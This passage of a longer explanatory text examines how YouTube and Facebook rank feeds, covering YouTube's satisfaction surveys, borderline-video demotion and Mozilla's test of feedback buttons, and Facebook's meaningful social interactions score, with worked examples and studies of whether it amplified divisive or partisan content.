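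It's debatable how much of this advantage is an error. People return to a channel partly because they like it, and a viewer who gives her favourite cook five stars every week may be rating it accurately. The division removes that preference along with any habit of rating familiar things generously, because the two look the same in the data. The correction is therefore partly a decision that viewers should see more new things.

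In the live test, the share of watch time going to content new to the viewer rose by 0.83 percentage points, the share going to familiar content fell by 0.63 points, and total watch time rose by 0.05%. But these results fall outside the 95% confidence intervals printed beside them. The interval for new content, for example, runs from −0.08 to +0.10. At least some of the printed numbers must be wrong, so a reader can't tell which changes were larger than chance would produce. Ren and colleagues also write that short-term satisfaction stayed stable, but their results table has no satisfaction measure.

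YouTube has launched the correction for several scores that predict user satisfaction, which shows that it still used predicted ratings in its ranking when the paper appeared in 2026.

### When a satisfied viewer has watched something false

A viewer who gives five stars to a video claiming that orange juice can cure cancer may be reporting his satisfaction accurately. He might lower his rating if he learned that the claim was false, but he answers the survey before he finds out. In that case, his rating is a poor guide to his considered judgement, and a higher response rate or a better prediction model would not fix the problem.

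Goodrow acknowledged in 2021 that flat-earth videos may leave some viewers very satisfied, but wrote that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend such poor material. He explained that clicks, watch time and surveys work well as signals for music and entertainment, but that YouTube's responsibility to its users and to society can take priority over them.

Goodrow also argued that surveys show such content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. That would keep it out of a feed that was the same for everyone, but a personalized feed ranked by predicted satisfaction would tend to show it to the few viewers who would give it five stars.

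YouTube therefore relies separately on human evaluators in many countries, who assess videos using published guidelines. To decide how authoritative a video is, they consider whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject requires and what reputation the speaker and channel have. YouTube promotes news and information videos more when they score higher. The evaluators also judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube calls a video borderline if it comes close to breaking the platform's rules without doing so, and recommends it less.

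YouGov reported that each evaluated video gets about nine opinions, and that certified experts must validate judgements in critical areas. For medical claims, for example, YouTube consults doctors. People can assess only a tiny fraction of the site's videos, so YouTube trains classifiers on the evaluators' consensus and applies them to all videos.

When YouTube announced in 2019 that it would demote borderline videos, it said the change would affect less than 1% of its content. The videos stayed on the site, where people could still reach them through search or links. Goodrow says YouTube didn't remove them because misinformation changes quickly and often lacks a clear consensus. Evaluators face the same difficulty but still have to score such videos.

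YouTube says the change led to a 70% drop in 2019 in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By March 2021 it had extended the demotion to every country where it operates, according to a YouTube leaflet. Its goal was to keep such views below 0.5% of all views.

The 70% figure comes from YouTube itself and doesn't cover viewing through subscriptions, searches or outside links. Goodrow wrote that most views of borderline content came from sources other than recommendations of unfamiliar channels. YouTube also gave no total number of hours. If it used the same classifiers to count borderline viewing as it did to demote videos, the count would also omit any video they missed. Mozilla (2021) had urged YouTube to let outside researchers verify its earlier claim of a 50% reduction.

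Satisfaction surveys contain some information about accuracy. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Ranking by survey answers can therefore reduce views of false content on average, but it doesn't help with viewers who believe and enjoy that content.

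### Whether YouTube acts on negative feedback

Viewers can also tell YouTube what they dislike without waiting for a survey. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether doing so changes what YouTube recommends. They wrote the report for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of the site's own forms of feedback: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the control group, clicking it sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button, so Mozilla could measure how often people give feedback without it.

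Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers December 2021 to June 2022, when the extension recorded about 568 million recommendations to 22,722 people. Of those people, 6,147 rejected a total of 30,314 videos. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and could analyse about 163 million pairs.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video the user had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of rejected and recommended videos by hand, and a machine learning model trained on those judgements estimated the similarity of the rest. In the control group, about 2.3% of the pairs contained a bad recommendation.

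Mozilla reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" prevented 12%, and "not interested" prevented 11%. If "Don't recommend channel" cut the 2.3% rate by the same share, about 13 of every 1,000 recommendations would still be too similar to something the viewer had rejected, down from 23.

The effect of "Don't recommend channel" is also easier to check. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent that request. The request prevented most of these recommendations, but not all.

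In Mozilla's accompanying survey, 39.3% of participants reported no change in their recommendations after trying to control them, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Another 23% had mixed results, often because the unwanted videos came back later, and 27.6% said the controls had worked.

YouTube rejected the criticism, saying the method didn't account for how its controls work, according to a press report, *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. The objection has some force, because a person who dislikes one horror trailer may want to see others, and Mozilla concedes that one rejection should not necessarily suppress a whole topic. The assistants judged whether two videos were similar, but the participants never said whether they wanted the second one. The participants had also chosen to join a project about YouTube recommendations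 people regret, so they may differ from ordinary viewers.

The random assignment still makes the comparison between buttons credible. YouTube's engineers treat dislikes and dismissals as signals of satisfaction, yet these had the weakest effect on later recommendations of similar videos. The experiment could not show whether YouTube gives them little weight or whether other evidence outweighs them. Someone who clicks dislike on political rants but keeps finishing them sends conflicting signals. Some of Mozilla's participants described "guilty pleasures" that they watched but didn't want YouTube to recommend, and Mozilla argued that explicit feedback should count for more than watch time in such cases.

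### Inferring value from several signals at once

A survey answer, a like and a finished video can each mislead in a different way. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as imperfect measurements of a hidden "latent value". The paper's model ranks videos on Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos.

The model first estimates a baseline for each signal that depends little on the particular video. It uses only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. A like is much stronger evidence from someone who likes one video in fifty than from someone who likes every second one. Similarly, forty seconds of viewing means more for a video that most people leave after ten.

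A second part of the model uses everything the system knows about the viewer and the video. It learns to account for only what the baseline could not, and summarizes the result in three numbers: how much the viewer is likely to watch, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether the response would be positive or negative. Likes, dislikes and survey answers help determine the third number.

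The ranking score uses the first and third numbers but not the second. Chang and colleagues reason that a tendency to respond is not evidence of preference unless we know whether the response is positive. By this reasoning, a video that draws many angry comments should not rank higher because of the number of comments alone.

The model predicted likes, dislikes and watch time better than YouTube's existing system at the same stage, but was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. The part of its score that reflects watching stayed roughly the same for short and long videos, whereas predicted watch time rose with length. It therefore reduces the advantage that longer videos have under valued watch time.

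In a 14-day live test, the new score raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, while the measures YouTube monitors for unwanted side effects did not change noticeably. Chang and colleagues don't define the enjoyment metric. If it uses some of the signals the model was trained on, the gain partly shows that the model learned them well. They note that their latent value differs from long-term user value. It describes one viewer's response to one video at one moment, so a video with false claims that people watch to the end, like and rate highly would still get a high score.

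## How Facebook built its meaningful social interactions score

Facebook introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) score in January 2018. The score assigned points to the ways people respond to each other's posts, such as liking, commenting and sharing, whereas YouTube tried to estimate value by asking viewers to rate videos. A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Facebook would measure its success by the number of meaningful interactions, but he did not explain how the company decided which interactions were meaningful.

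The details came out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. That September, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* described the score and its effects. In October, Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* explained how Facebook had chosen the points.

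Outsiders can check only some of this. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, released three notes from an internal series on the metric. They held back two others, which they said contained sensitive information about Facebook.

### Two reasons for the change

Zuckerberg announced the change on January 11, 2018. According to Fortune (2018), he wrote that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement, but wrote that the time they did spend would be more valuable.

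He based this on research into well-being that two Facebook researchers had summarised a month earlier in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, University of Michigan students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes felt worse at the end of the day than those assigned to post or chat with friends there. A study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University found that people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts on their personal pages reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger when the exchanges were with close friends, and broadcasting status updates wasn't enough to produce them.

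This research supports a feed that helps close friends talk to each other much more strongly than one that rewards interaction in general. Ginsberg and Burke also cite a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, yet every like adds to MSI. The benefits they describe came mostly from conversations that no new ranking formula had prompted. Someone who comments because the feed showed them an irritating post may not benefit in the same way.

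Facebook also had a business problem. Comments, likes and reshares all declined during 2017, according to memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed. What the company called "original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and a photo about the death of a family dog, also fell, continuing a years-long decline that Facebook had failed to stop. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

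A Facebook data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams did conclude that the growing amount of video and other professional material was probably part of the cause. Facebook therefore wanted the new ranking to bring comments back and encourage ordinary users to post.

The two motives overlapped. In an internal training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg was open about part of the commercial case but said much less about the falling number of comments. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes him as saying that time people spend interacting in the feed is "more profitable" than time they spend passively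 watching video.

The motives lead to different measures of success, however. A company concerned about well-being would want to know whether people felt better after using Facebook, while one trying to reverse a fall in comments would only need to count them. Facebook built its score from counts, so the score could rise as the business problem eased even if nobody's well-being had improved.

### Setting the weights in little over a month

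Facebook's News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a working formula by the end of the year. In a note dated December 21, staff asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide, in little over a month, how much a like should count relative to a comment. Metz reports that their answer combined surveys, experiments and a lot of judgement.

The surveys reached more than 69,000 people in five of the countries with the most Facebook users. Facebook asked them what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff used the answers to compare types of interaction, such as comments and shares, and types of relationship, such as close friends and acquaintances. They wrote that the results helped them "validate" and "fine tune" what they had learned from usage data.

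People said that who they interacted with mattered more than how they interacted. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the resharer and the resharer's friends.

Facebook also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes than usual and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving a given amount of feedback. In an invented example, 1,000 extra likes lead people to write one more post, while 1,000 extra comments lead them to write 30. An analyst who wanted more original posts could then make a comment worth 30 times as much as a like. Facebook used the experiments to help build its scale, though it may not have converted the results into points this directly.

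This method measures how well feedback motivates the person who posted, which is only weak evidence of whether readers were glad to see the post. Someone who gets forty angry replies to an insulting post may be encouraged to post again, and the experiment would count that next post as evidence that comments are valuable.

Facebook's survey asked people about kinds of interaction, but the note doesn't mention any questions about the posts that prompted the interactions or what the comments said. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told CNN that this made the research look quite limited. People who are asked whether they value comments from friends will probably think of congratulations or good advice, so Facebook can't infer from their answers how much they would value the comments under a post about immigration.

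### What each interaction was worth

The December note listed the final weights for the first half of 2018. The Journal published a similar list, with one clear conflict.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 in Metz; 30 in Hagey and Horwitz |

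Hagey and Horwitz also list a "reply to an invite" at 5 points, separately from an RSVP. The two articles may draw on different versions of the score, or a reporter may have misread a document. The conflict matters little because most posts are not event invitations.

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. "So sorry for your loss" and "You people are all idiots" each have five different words, so both earned 30 points, while "Happy birthday!" was too short. The test takes little computation in any language that software can split into words, and it excludes very short replies, but it can't distinguish a kind comment from a hostile one.

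Facebook then multiplied the points by a number representing how close the people were:

MSI points = interaction points × closeness multiplier

The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Metz gives no figure for friends, so the examples below use an assumed value of 1.

On that assumption, the formula doesn't fit the survey very well. People had told Facebook that the relationship mattered more than the type of interaction. But a significant comment is worth 30 times as many points as a like, while an interaction with a friend is worth only a little more than three times as many as the same interaction with a stranger. A stranger's five-word comment is therefore worth 9 points and a friend's like is worth 1. Facebook may have given especially close friends a higher multiplier, but only a very high one would have closed this gap.

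A reshare with five words of commentary also earned 30 points, the same as a significant comment, even though many people in the survey cared little about having their posts reshared. The points make more sense if Facebook saw a reshare as starting a new conversation between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but then the value goes to them rather than to the person who wrote the original post.

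### Counting interactions and predicting them

MSI had two uses at Facebook, which people often confuse. One was to measure success by counting interactions that had already happened. Staff could add up the points across the platform, or compare the totals for users with and without a new feature. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points above as part of this scoring system.

Ranking requires predictions, because Facebook has to order the feed before the user responds to it. Narayanan pieced together a likely version of the ranking formula from Facebook's public descriptions and Haugen's documents. A simplified form is:

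ranking score = closeness × [w1·P(like) + w2·P(reaction) + w3·P(significant comment) + …]

This is the weighted sum of predictions described earlier, multiplied by closeness. Narayanan takes the published points to be the weights. That is plausible, since a company that wants to increase a total would naturally rank posts by how much it predicts each will add to it. But this is still a reconstruction, and Facebook could use one set of numbers to judge results and a somewhat different set to rank posts.

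Narayanan argues that Facebook would not need the closeness multiplier just to predict engagement, because if people engage more with friends' posts than with brands' posts, the prediction models should learn this from the data. He concludes that Facebook added the multiplier to favour friends and family even when this would reduce engagement somewhat in the short term. The multiplier is therefore the part of the formula that most clearly reflects Facebook's judgement about what is good for users.

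Besides the user's own response, the ranking system used downstream MSI, which rewarded a post for interactions predicted further along its chain of reshares. Suppose Ana is unlikely to comment on a post but might reshare it to her friend Ben, whose friends would probably argue about it. The predicted argument could move the post up Ana's feed, even though she would never see most of the comments.

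In an internal memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook employees planned to remove the value of the "Downstream Share MSI" model from the ranking of all posts in a test group. They would then measure the effect on several outcomes, including "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (a session is a visit to the app). The plan shows that staff treated this model's prediction, one of those in the ranking formula, separately from the overall MSI count, which they would still use to judge the result.

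Of the four places described earlier where a metric can act as a goal, the predictions belong to the value function objective. The count could serve as a topline objective for the company, a yearly target for a team or one of the metrics used to decide whether a feature launches. So if Facebook removed downstream predictions from the ranking, teams would still have the same reason to want more comments.

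### A family photo and a quarrel

In a hypothetical example of how the points add up, a family photo receives 60 likes, 4 reactions and 2 significant comments, all from friends. A quarrel among strangers receives 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 significant comments.

| | Family photo | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 × 1 = 60 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Reactions | 4 × 5 = 20 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments | 2 × 30 = 60 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
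| Total before the multiplier | 140 | 1,010 |
| Closeness multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI points | 140 | 303 |

The photo has more interactions than the quarrel, 66 against 60, but the quarrel gets more than twice as many points because half its interactions are comments long enough to score highly. It keeps that lead even though the penalty for strangers removes 70% of its points. Facebook would have had to lower the multiplier for strangers from 0.3 to below about 0.14 to put the photo first. If the people quarrelling had belonged to the same group, the quarrel would have earned 505 points.

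Even without the angry reactions, the quarrel would still earn 273 points, nearly all from comments. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The photo would need six additional significant comments from friends to overtake the quarrel.

These totals show how much each post adds to Facebook's measure of success. They don't settle what any one person sees, since the ranking depends on that person's predicted responses. Take a friend of the family who also sometimes gets drawn into arguments, and assume these probabilities:

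| | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(significant comment) | Closeness | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Quarrel | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

The photo narrowly ranks first in this friend's feed. Suppose the system also predicts that reshares further along the chain will earn the quarrel another 0.2 points and the photo none, and adds these points to the score. The quarrel then rises to 0.82 and ranks first, even though the friend's own predicted response hasn't changed.

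A post announcing a new baby might attract fifty warm comments and outscore almost any argument. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, had such conversations in mind when he announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*, giving the example of a friend asking for advice or for recommendations before a trip. Such posts would do well under MSI, as they should. But the formula rewards an argument just as much if it draws the same number of comments.

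### What the score left out

MSI changed the weights on engagement and added an adjustment for closeness, but it did not include the reader's own rating of a post. YouTube uses survey answers to predict how a viewer would rate each video, whereas Facebook's 69,000 respondents helped set a few weights that would apply to every post. If a reader commented that a post was worthless or left an angry reaction, the post's MSI score would rise.

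Other parts of the feed accounted for some of these problems. Ginsberg and Burke wrote in December 2017 that Facebook already demoted clickbait and false news, and favoured posts from people's closest friends because users had asked for this in surveys. Mosseri said that goading people into commenting did not count as meaningful interaction, and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that did it. But Facebook can demote only the posts it can identify, and an article that provokes an argument without asking for comments isn't engagement bait in the usual sense.

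The metric seems to have had few such filters at first. Cameron and colleagues list a note on how Facebook planned to exclude engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments from one version of it, so bullying comments had presumably counted as meaningful social interactions before then.

*What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, by Litt, Zhao and colleagues, including Moira Burke of Facebook, reports on a survey in which more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan described a recent social interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical impact, which Facebook's points could miss. A two-word message telling someone that a test result is clear could have all three kinds of impact, but the launch formula would treat it as too short to count as significant unless it came with a photo or video. Every message in an exchange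 of lengthy insults would count.

Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (January 2021) describes a broader use of surveys. The company asked people whether a post was worth their time, as well as how meaningful they had found an interaction with friends, and took the answers into account when combining its predictions. The question about whether a post was worth their time is closer to a judgement of the post itself, but this account describes the system three years after the launch.

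Facebook defended the original design when CNN asked about it in 2021. A spokeswoman said MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. She said a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to the new metric. She also said Facebook had run three tests before the launch, applying the score at different strengths to a subset of users.

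She was right that the feed already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them, as Mosseri's announcement confirms. But changing the weights of those signals can produce a very different order, as in the example of the family photo and the quarrel. Facebook had also changed the goals it gave its product teams, which Zuckerberg had called a "major change".

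Facebook also researched which kinds of feedback people value and which kinds encourage them to post, though these questions are narrower than the metric's name suggests. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CNN that "rewiring the whole network" called for thousands of different tests. He also disputed the assumption that Facebook is mainly a place for friends and family. In Myanmar, he said, people use it more as a news service, so a score that treats a comment as part of a personal relationship may measure something quite different there.

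More tests of the same kind would not have shown Facebook what publishers and political parties would write once 30 points for a comment applied to everyone. As in the experiments with chronological feeds, they were still writing for the old ranking during the tests.

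## Did Facebook's change amplify divisive content?

Some of the harshest criticism of MSI came from Facebook's own staff. In internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, a team of data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news. In other memos, researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," which the new ranking rewarded heavily. The data scientists concluded that the extra weight on reshared posts was giving angry people a bigger audience.

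Checking that conclusion requires comparing the feeds people saw under MSI with the feeds they would have seen without it. Outside researchers can't do this directly, so they have counted reactions to public posts, clicks on news links and the posts that pages publish. They have also used different stand-ins for divisiveness, including angry reactions, partisan sources, unreliable news and politics in general. These overlap only partly, since a dry report on a budget vote is political without being divisive.

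### What the internal memos establish

The finding about reshares means that a reshared post was more likely than other posts to be false, toxic or violent. That could have been just as true in 2017, before MSI existed, so the finding doesn't show by itself that the new ranking made anything worse.

Suppose that 4% of reshares and 1% of other posts contain misinformation. If reshares make up 20% of what people see, 1.6% of the feed is misinformation. If a new formula raises reshares to 30% of the feed, that share rises to 1.9%. The size of the increase depends on how many reshares the formula added and how often the added ones contained misinformation, and Hagey and Horwitz report neither number.

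Facebook's finding about the angry emoji has the same limitation. By 2019, the company's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were "disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. MSI's extra points for angry reactions would tend to favour such posts, but the finding doesn't measure by how much.

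Facebook's experiments are better evidence because they changed the ranking itself. In early tests, the company reduced the weight of downstream MSI for posts about health and civic matters, and less false content spread. This suggests that downstream MSI had helped false posts spread. But the tests covered only that part of the formula and those two subjects, and they measured false content rather than divisive content.

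Another memo described some benefits of MSI. Posts shared by people's close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. This suggests the closeness multiplier improved the feed, while the points for comments and reshares made it worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm outweighed the benefits, but they don't explain how Facebook compared the two.

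Facebook publicly replied to a larger claim than its data scientists had made. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a company spokesman. He added that research showed some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is a good reason not to blame MSI for American polarization as a whole. But a ranking change can make a feed angrier without being the source of the anger, and Stone didn't deny in that statement that MSI had done so.

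A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on harmful content, objected to how journalists were reading the leaks. The former employee told Platformer that most of the documents were posts and comment threads from Workplace, an internal version of Facebook where any employee could write about anything. Many of the writers, the former employee said, knew little about the subject and had no part in the decisions they discussed. The leaked copies omit names and job titles, so readers can't easily tell an expert from someone with no expertise or involvement.

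This warning is a reason to doubt any story that treats a comment thread as a company debate. It applies less to the reshare finding, which Hagey and Horwitz attribute to researchers whose job was to study such content. But outsiders can't check how those researchers defined toxicity or which posts they sampled.

### Reactions to news stories and party pages

NewsWhip, which tracks social media activity, published an early outside assessment in March 2019. Likes, comments, shares and other reactions in the first months of that year were 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019). Articles about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political stories. Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher, but left-leaning pages also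 drew many.

The figures are consistent with MSI rewarding provocation, but they measure reactions rather than what Facebook showed people. A story can collect more angry reactions because more people saw it or because the people who saw it were angrier. Nieman Lab also cautions that this material might have risen even if the ranking hadn't boosted it.

The most-shared story on Facebook in early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might have been near Waco, Texas. It received nearly twice as many shares as the next story. The headline placed him "In Our Area", so people far from Waco probably passed it on as a local warning. A score based on comments and shares promotes frightening stories like this one as well as arguments, and a study that measures only political division would miss them.

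In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) collected the comments, shares and reactions on the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local American parties. They fitted a changepoint model, which estimates when a series stops following its earlier pattern. Local Republican and Democratic parties had received similar responses for years, but near the end of 2018, responses to Republican posts rose far above those to Democratic ones.

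Reuning gave the number of shares in an interview with his university, which Kissell published as *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*. The last row of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Shares of local parties' posts | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| January to June 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |
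| Increase | about 11 times | about 3.6 times |

Democratic parties posted more often than Republican ones in the first half of 2019, so the Republicans' lead did not come from posting more. Shares of Democratic posts also more than tripled, which suggests that something increased sharing of local political posts in general, and of Republican posts most of all.

The researchers also looked at Twitter and found no matching rise for Republican groups there, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. If Republican voters had just become more excited about politics, some of that excitement should have appeared on Twitter too. The comparison therefore suggests a cause specific to Facebook, though that cause might have been a change in who used the site or how local parties used it.

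MSI alone doesn't easily explain the timing. Facebook announced the change in January 2018, but the break came in the autumn, around the midterm elections. Party volunteers could have needed months to learn what worked, or Facebook could have adjusted the formula again. Reuning and his colleagues say that the date matches what the leaked documents revealed about the algorithm, but that they can't identify the cause because Facebook doesn't disclose how it ranks posts.

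They also did not measure whether the posts were divisive. A Republican page's notice about a local event counted the same as a post attacking immigrants. Their results are evidence that some political pages gained far more than others, which matters for elections, but hostile posts may not be the reason.

Facebook made several other changes to the feed at about the same time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) lists a demotion of engagement bait in December 2017 and boosts for news from trusted and local sources in 2018. These changes make it hard for any study that finds a break in 2018 to isolate the effect of MSI.

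### Clicks on partisan and unreliable news

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset and found more mixed results. It studied how often Americans viewed, clicked on and responded to links to 1,231 news sites between January 2017 and December 2020. Facebook had released these counts to researchers, with random noise added to protect users' privacy. It broke the counts down by users' politics, which it estimated from the political pages they followed.

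Each site had a score for its political leaning, based on which registered voters shared its links on Twitter, and a quality score based on expert ratings. The researchers used the leaning scores to measure how far apart the two sides' reading was:

ideological gap = | average leaning of sites conservatives clicked − average leaning of sites liberals clicked |

Engagement with news fell through 2017, then rose from the start of 2018 until early 2020. The gap between conservatives and liberals had been narrowing, but it widened moderately around the time of the MSI change, then narrowed again until 2020. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites dropped suddenly in March 2018, when one group of especially low-quality sites almost disappeared from the data. The share then partly recovered.

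This gives some support to the claim that MSI favoured partisan news, but the effect was modest and did not last. The gap widened much more in 2020, when engagement was falling and Facebook had reportedly reduced the weight of reshares. The pandemic and a presidential campaign began to dominate the news in the same months. Fraxanet and colleagues conclude that engagement has no simple relationship with partisan reading or poor-quality news, and they don't claim that the ranking changes caused either shift.

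The study's best contribution may be its explanation of how a neutral-looking formula could favour partisan material. For each view of a news link, people at the political extremes were more likely than moderates to comment, like or react angrily.

Suppose 100 committed partisans see one article and 6% of them comment, while 200 moderates see another and 2% comment. Although half as many people saw the partisan article, it gets six comments and the other gets four. A formula with a large weight on comments would show the partisan article to more people. Some of them would also comment, and its lead would grow, even if nobody at Facebook preferred partisan articles.

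Reshares had one of the flattest patterns, so under this explanation the points for comments were more to blame, whereas Facebook employees blamed reshares in internal memos. The two accounts are compatible, because a post can spread through reshares and then gain points from the arguments beneath it, but they would lead to different fixes. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that reducing the weight of reshares in 2020 without changing the weight of comments might have made the U-shaped signals relatively more important.

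The data can't show how an individual's reading changed, so a few thousand very active people might account for much of the widening gap. Another limitation is that the scores apply to whole sites, so an inflammatory article from a respectable newspaper gets the newspaper's score.

### Whether pages became more political

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) reports the largest estimated effect. The researchers recruited 1,115 American users, who let them collect the names of the public pages and groups they followed, about 251,000 in total. They then downloaded the posts made since 2012 by a random 10% of those pages and groups, more than 193 million posts. They used a language model to label each post as political or non-political, and its labels matched their own hand labels on 97% of a 500-post sample.

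A statistical model trained on data from before January 2018 predicted what pages would have posted without MSI. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what they actually posted. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. The estimated effect on the number of political posts was below 1% throughout.

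These percentages are relative increases, so the absolute changes are smaller. Political posts made up about 18% of what was available to users over the whole decade. A 15.5% increase would raise that share by 2.8 percentage points, to 20.8%. The four-year estimate would raise it to 22%.

Zaman and his co-authors infer that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that attracted little engagement, while political posts survived because they provoke discussion. Their data can't show this, because they counted the posts that pages and groups published, including those that Facebook showed to almost nobody.

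If the numbers are right, the mix of posts being published seems to have changed. If 18 of every 100 posts were political at first, then for that share to reach 20.8% without any additional political posts, the number of non-political posts would have to fall from 82 to about 69. Ranking could cause such a drop only indirectly. For example, the owner of a gardening page might stop posting after losing its audience, while a political page that still gets comments continues. Pages may also have posted less for reasons unrelated to ranking.

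The estimate also leaves out most of what people saw. In Facebook's own reports for 2021 and 2022, posts from followed pages and groups made up 30–40% of feed views. MSI was supposed to replace posts from pages with posts from friends, so people could have seen less politics from pages even as the pages became more political. If pages and groups fell from 50% of someone's feed to 35% while the political share of their posts rose from 18% to 20.8%, their political posts would shrink from 9% of the feed to about 7.3%. Friends' political posts could add to that figure, but the study has no data on them.

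Zaman and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe their results as directional evidence and warn that the results could have been affected by elections, the pandemic and overlapping ranking changes. Their four-year estimate covers a period that includes all three and extends past early 2021, when Facebook began reducing political content in the feed. The first-year estimate is easier to connect to MSI, though it includes the 2018 midterms.

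### What divisive posts do to the people who see them

Even if MSI led people to see more hostile posts, it might not have changed how they felt about their political opponents. Researchers usually study these feelings as affective polarization, which means warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility towards the other. They often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

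The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Changing the ranking changed what people saw. A chronological feed, for example, contained significantly more posts from moderate friends, according to UT Austin's *first findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Michigan Public (2023) reported that the changes also had a substantial effect on how people behaved on the site.

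Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed or removing reshares barely changed users' political attitudes and had no detectable effect on polarization. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

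The reshare experiment suggests that a few months without reshares in one's own feed won't make someone less partisan. It removed the posts that Facebook's researchers had found to be full of toxic material, but it was not a direct test of the memos' complaint. MSI had been in place for more than two years by then, and the experiment could not undo whatever people had already come to believe. Participants' friends and favourite pages also still used reshares, and could pass on what they had seen.

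In 2020, Facebook was also running emergency measures against harmful posts. Critics of the chronological-feed study have called these measures "break-glass" changes. If they had already removed many of the worst posts from the ordinary feed, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an ordinary feed that was unusually mild. Fraxanet and colleagues cite this as an example of how an undisclosed adjustment can affect a well-designed study.

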